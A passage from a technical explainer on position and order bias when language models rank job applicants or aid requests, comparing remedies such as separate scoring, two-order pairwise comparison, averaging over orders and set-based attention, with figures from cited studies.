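| Train twice on the data, with new random orders each time | 68.6% | 9.8 points |
| Average over 2 random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 points |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points |
| Encode each option separately | 60.5% | 0 |
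| Process the options as a set, without retraining | 66.8% | 0 |
| Process the options as a set, with training | 67.9% | 0 |

The correction for position failed even though the researchers estimated it for this particular model. They attribute the failure to order effects that vary by question, which a single correction per position cannot remove.

The effect of order also grew with the number of options. The OpenAI Decisions API, a commercial service for such choices, had an order gap of 2.2% of its average accuracy with four options and 55.8% with 151. Part of this increase comes from the measure, because the researchers tested as many orders as there were options, so with 151 options an answer counted only if it was right in all 151 orders.

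### Scoring each person separately

If the model scores each applicant in a separate call, the scores are equivariant but cannot depend on the other applicants. A scholarship committee that wants to compare applicants from the same school would have to put the school average in every prompt. The program should calculate this average, because a language model that summarises the whole list could reintroduce an order effect.

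The form of the question affects how consistently models penalize missing qualifications. When Roy and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100, removing three required qualifications lowered the average score in all 14 jobs for three models and in 13 for MiniMax. When they asked only whether to shortlist the applicant, DeepSeek, the best model on this test, shortlisted the weaker version less often in 12 of the 14 jobs, and Nemotron did so in only two.

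Scores from different models are not interchangeable. The score that best separated a model's own acceptances from its rejections ranged from 53 to 73 across models. An employer should therefore use the same model for everyone competing for the same job.

Separate scoring may also change which groups benefit. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for charitable aid from people with different names. When the models rated one request at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants instead came 0.067 places lower than White ones, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. These effects are small.

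Vohra and Ravikiran looked for a similar reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find one. When they gave Lukk's aid requests to their five models, the effects were in the same directions as in the original results but were too imprecise to confirm them. An employer who switches to separate scoring to remove order effects should therefore repeat any tests for discrimination in the new format.

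Separate encoding had low accuracy in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, where the model processed each option without seeing the question. It did especially badly on questions such as "which is not …", with 44% correct compared with 68% for the model without a remedy. This result is less relevant to separate calls for each applicant, because each call can include the full job description.

### Asking in both orders

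A program can compare candidates by presenting each pair to the language model in both orders and counting a win only if the same person wins both times. Otherwise the pair is tied. These are the only two possible orders, so the result cannot depend on which person the file lists first.

With the bonus of 0.25 for coming second, A and B tie, A and C tie, and B beats C. If a win counts as one point and a tie as half a point, B gets 1.5 points, A gets 1 and C gets 0.5, so B gets the place. The bonus can no longer create a circle. If the bonus were 0.5, all three pairs would tie and a lottery would be needed.

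The method is most useful if ties are rare. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measured how often four models reversed their choice between two summaries of the same text when the order changed. Each model judged 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to choose a winner each time. GPT-OSS-120B reversed 24% of its choices and DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed 53%, so a two-order check with DeepSeek as the judge would result in ties for more than half the pairs. An employer should report the share of ties along with the results, because a model that always picks the second candidate would tie every pair and so pass any test for order effects.

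Some evidence suggests that such ties are meaningful. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that averaging over both orders better accounted for models' preferences, and interpreted order effects as a way for models to express indifference when forced to choose. On this view, a model that always picks the first option prefers neither strongly over the other. But Roy and colleagues used résumés that differed in qualifications by design, and order still affected the choices. Treating a reversal as a tie can therefore hide a real difference between two applicants.

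Letting the model itself declare a tie has the same weakness. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of résumés, with the option not to choose. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly labelled 99% of equally qualified pairs as ties, and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. When one résumé had an extra relevant qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose it in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-4o mini in 50% to 59%. For most models, over 90% of the errors on unequal pairs were failures to choose rather than choices of the weaker candidate, and if a lottery then decides those pairs, the better-qualified applicant loses half the time.

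### Averaging over sampled orders

As with other networks, a program should average scores or probabilities rather than final choices. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, using two random orders reduced the order gap from 10.4 points to 7.0, four reduced it to 5.0 and eight to 3.5. Each doubling of the number of orders reduced the gap by less than the one before. Drawing the orders at random treats everyone alike before the draw, but the orders drawn may still determine whether someone near the cut-off is selected.

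A program can choose the orders more systematically by rotating the list. For four applicants, the rotations are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each applicant appears in each position exactly once, so a fixed bonus for any position cancels out after four calls, or ten calls for ten applicants.

Rotation does not remove the influence of neighbours, however. B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, so if A is weak and makes the next applicant look better, B usually benefits. Starting from ACBD would give that advantage to C. Four people can be arranged in six such cycles, and ten people in 362,880, so the result can depend on which cycle the original list belongs to. This may be why rotation did slightly worse than eight random orders on a set of difficult questions with up to ten options, leaving a gap of 8.7 points compared with 7.8.

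Liu and colleagues also tested a method that first scored each option alone and then averaged over rotations of a shortlist. It had no order gap and an average accuracy of 68.5%, but used 14 to 32 times as many tokens as a single run. An employer who already shortlists applicants could apply the same idea, as long as the order of applicants in the file does not affect who is shortlisted.

### Processing the candidates as a set

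The last approach changes how the model reads the prompt. Shuffling the words within a résumé would destroy its meaning, so the model must keep their order but ignore the order of the résumés. This takes two changes:

1. Every résumé starts at the same position number. If the instructions take up positions 1 to 100, the first word of every résumé is at position 101.
2. The words in a résumé can attend to the instructions and to earlier words in the same résumé, but not to other résumés. The part of the model that produces the answer can attend to all of them.

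Rearranging the résumés then changes nothing the model can use, apart from possible rounding differences. The prompt must identify applicants by a name or code that stays with them when the order changes, because a label such as "Candidate 2" would again give the model their position in the list.

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) introduced a version called Set-Based Prompting, which works on an existing model without retraining. Special markers show where the unordered part of the prompt begins and ends and where each item starts. Accuracy fell, probably because the models had not been trained on text in this form. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reports that additional training on such prompts significantly improved accuracy.

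PINE, another method that needs no retraining, makes the attention mask and position information affect every document equally but requires extra computation, according to *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024). *Set-LLM* (2025) changes both the mask and the positions and then trains the model. Its accuracy on four benchmarks did not fall when the researchers chose the worst order for the model. In a single run, it also did better than the strongest alternative tested, which needed a run for every order.

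Liu and colleagues call their version tree attention. With training, it matched the ordinary model's average accuracy of 67.9% and had no order gap. It scored 1.1 points lower without retraining. Each training step took about 20% longer, but a typical short question took 39 milliseconds to answer, close to the ordinary model's 36.

Tree attention limits how the model can compare candidates. The model processes each candidate separately, then combines the results into a summary that it uses to score all of them, similar to the pooled networks described earlier. If the best choice depends on a detailed comparison between two résumés, the summary has to preserve the relevant details of both.

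No one has yet tested these set-based methods the way Roy and colleagues tested résumé comparisons, trying every order when the better candidate is known. The methods also require access to the model's attention mask and position numbers. An employer who can only send text to a commercial chatbot would have to score candidates separately, compare pairs in both orders, or average over several orders.
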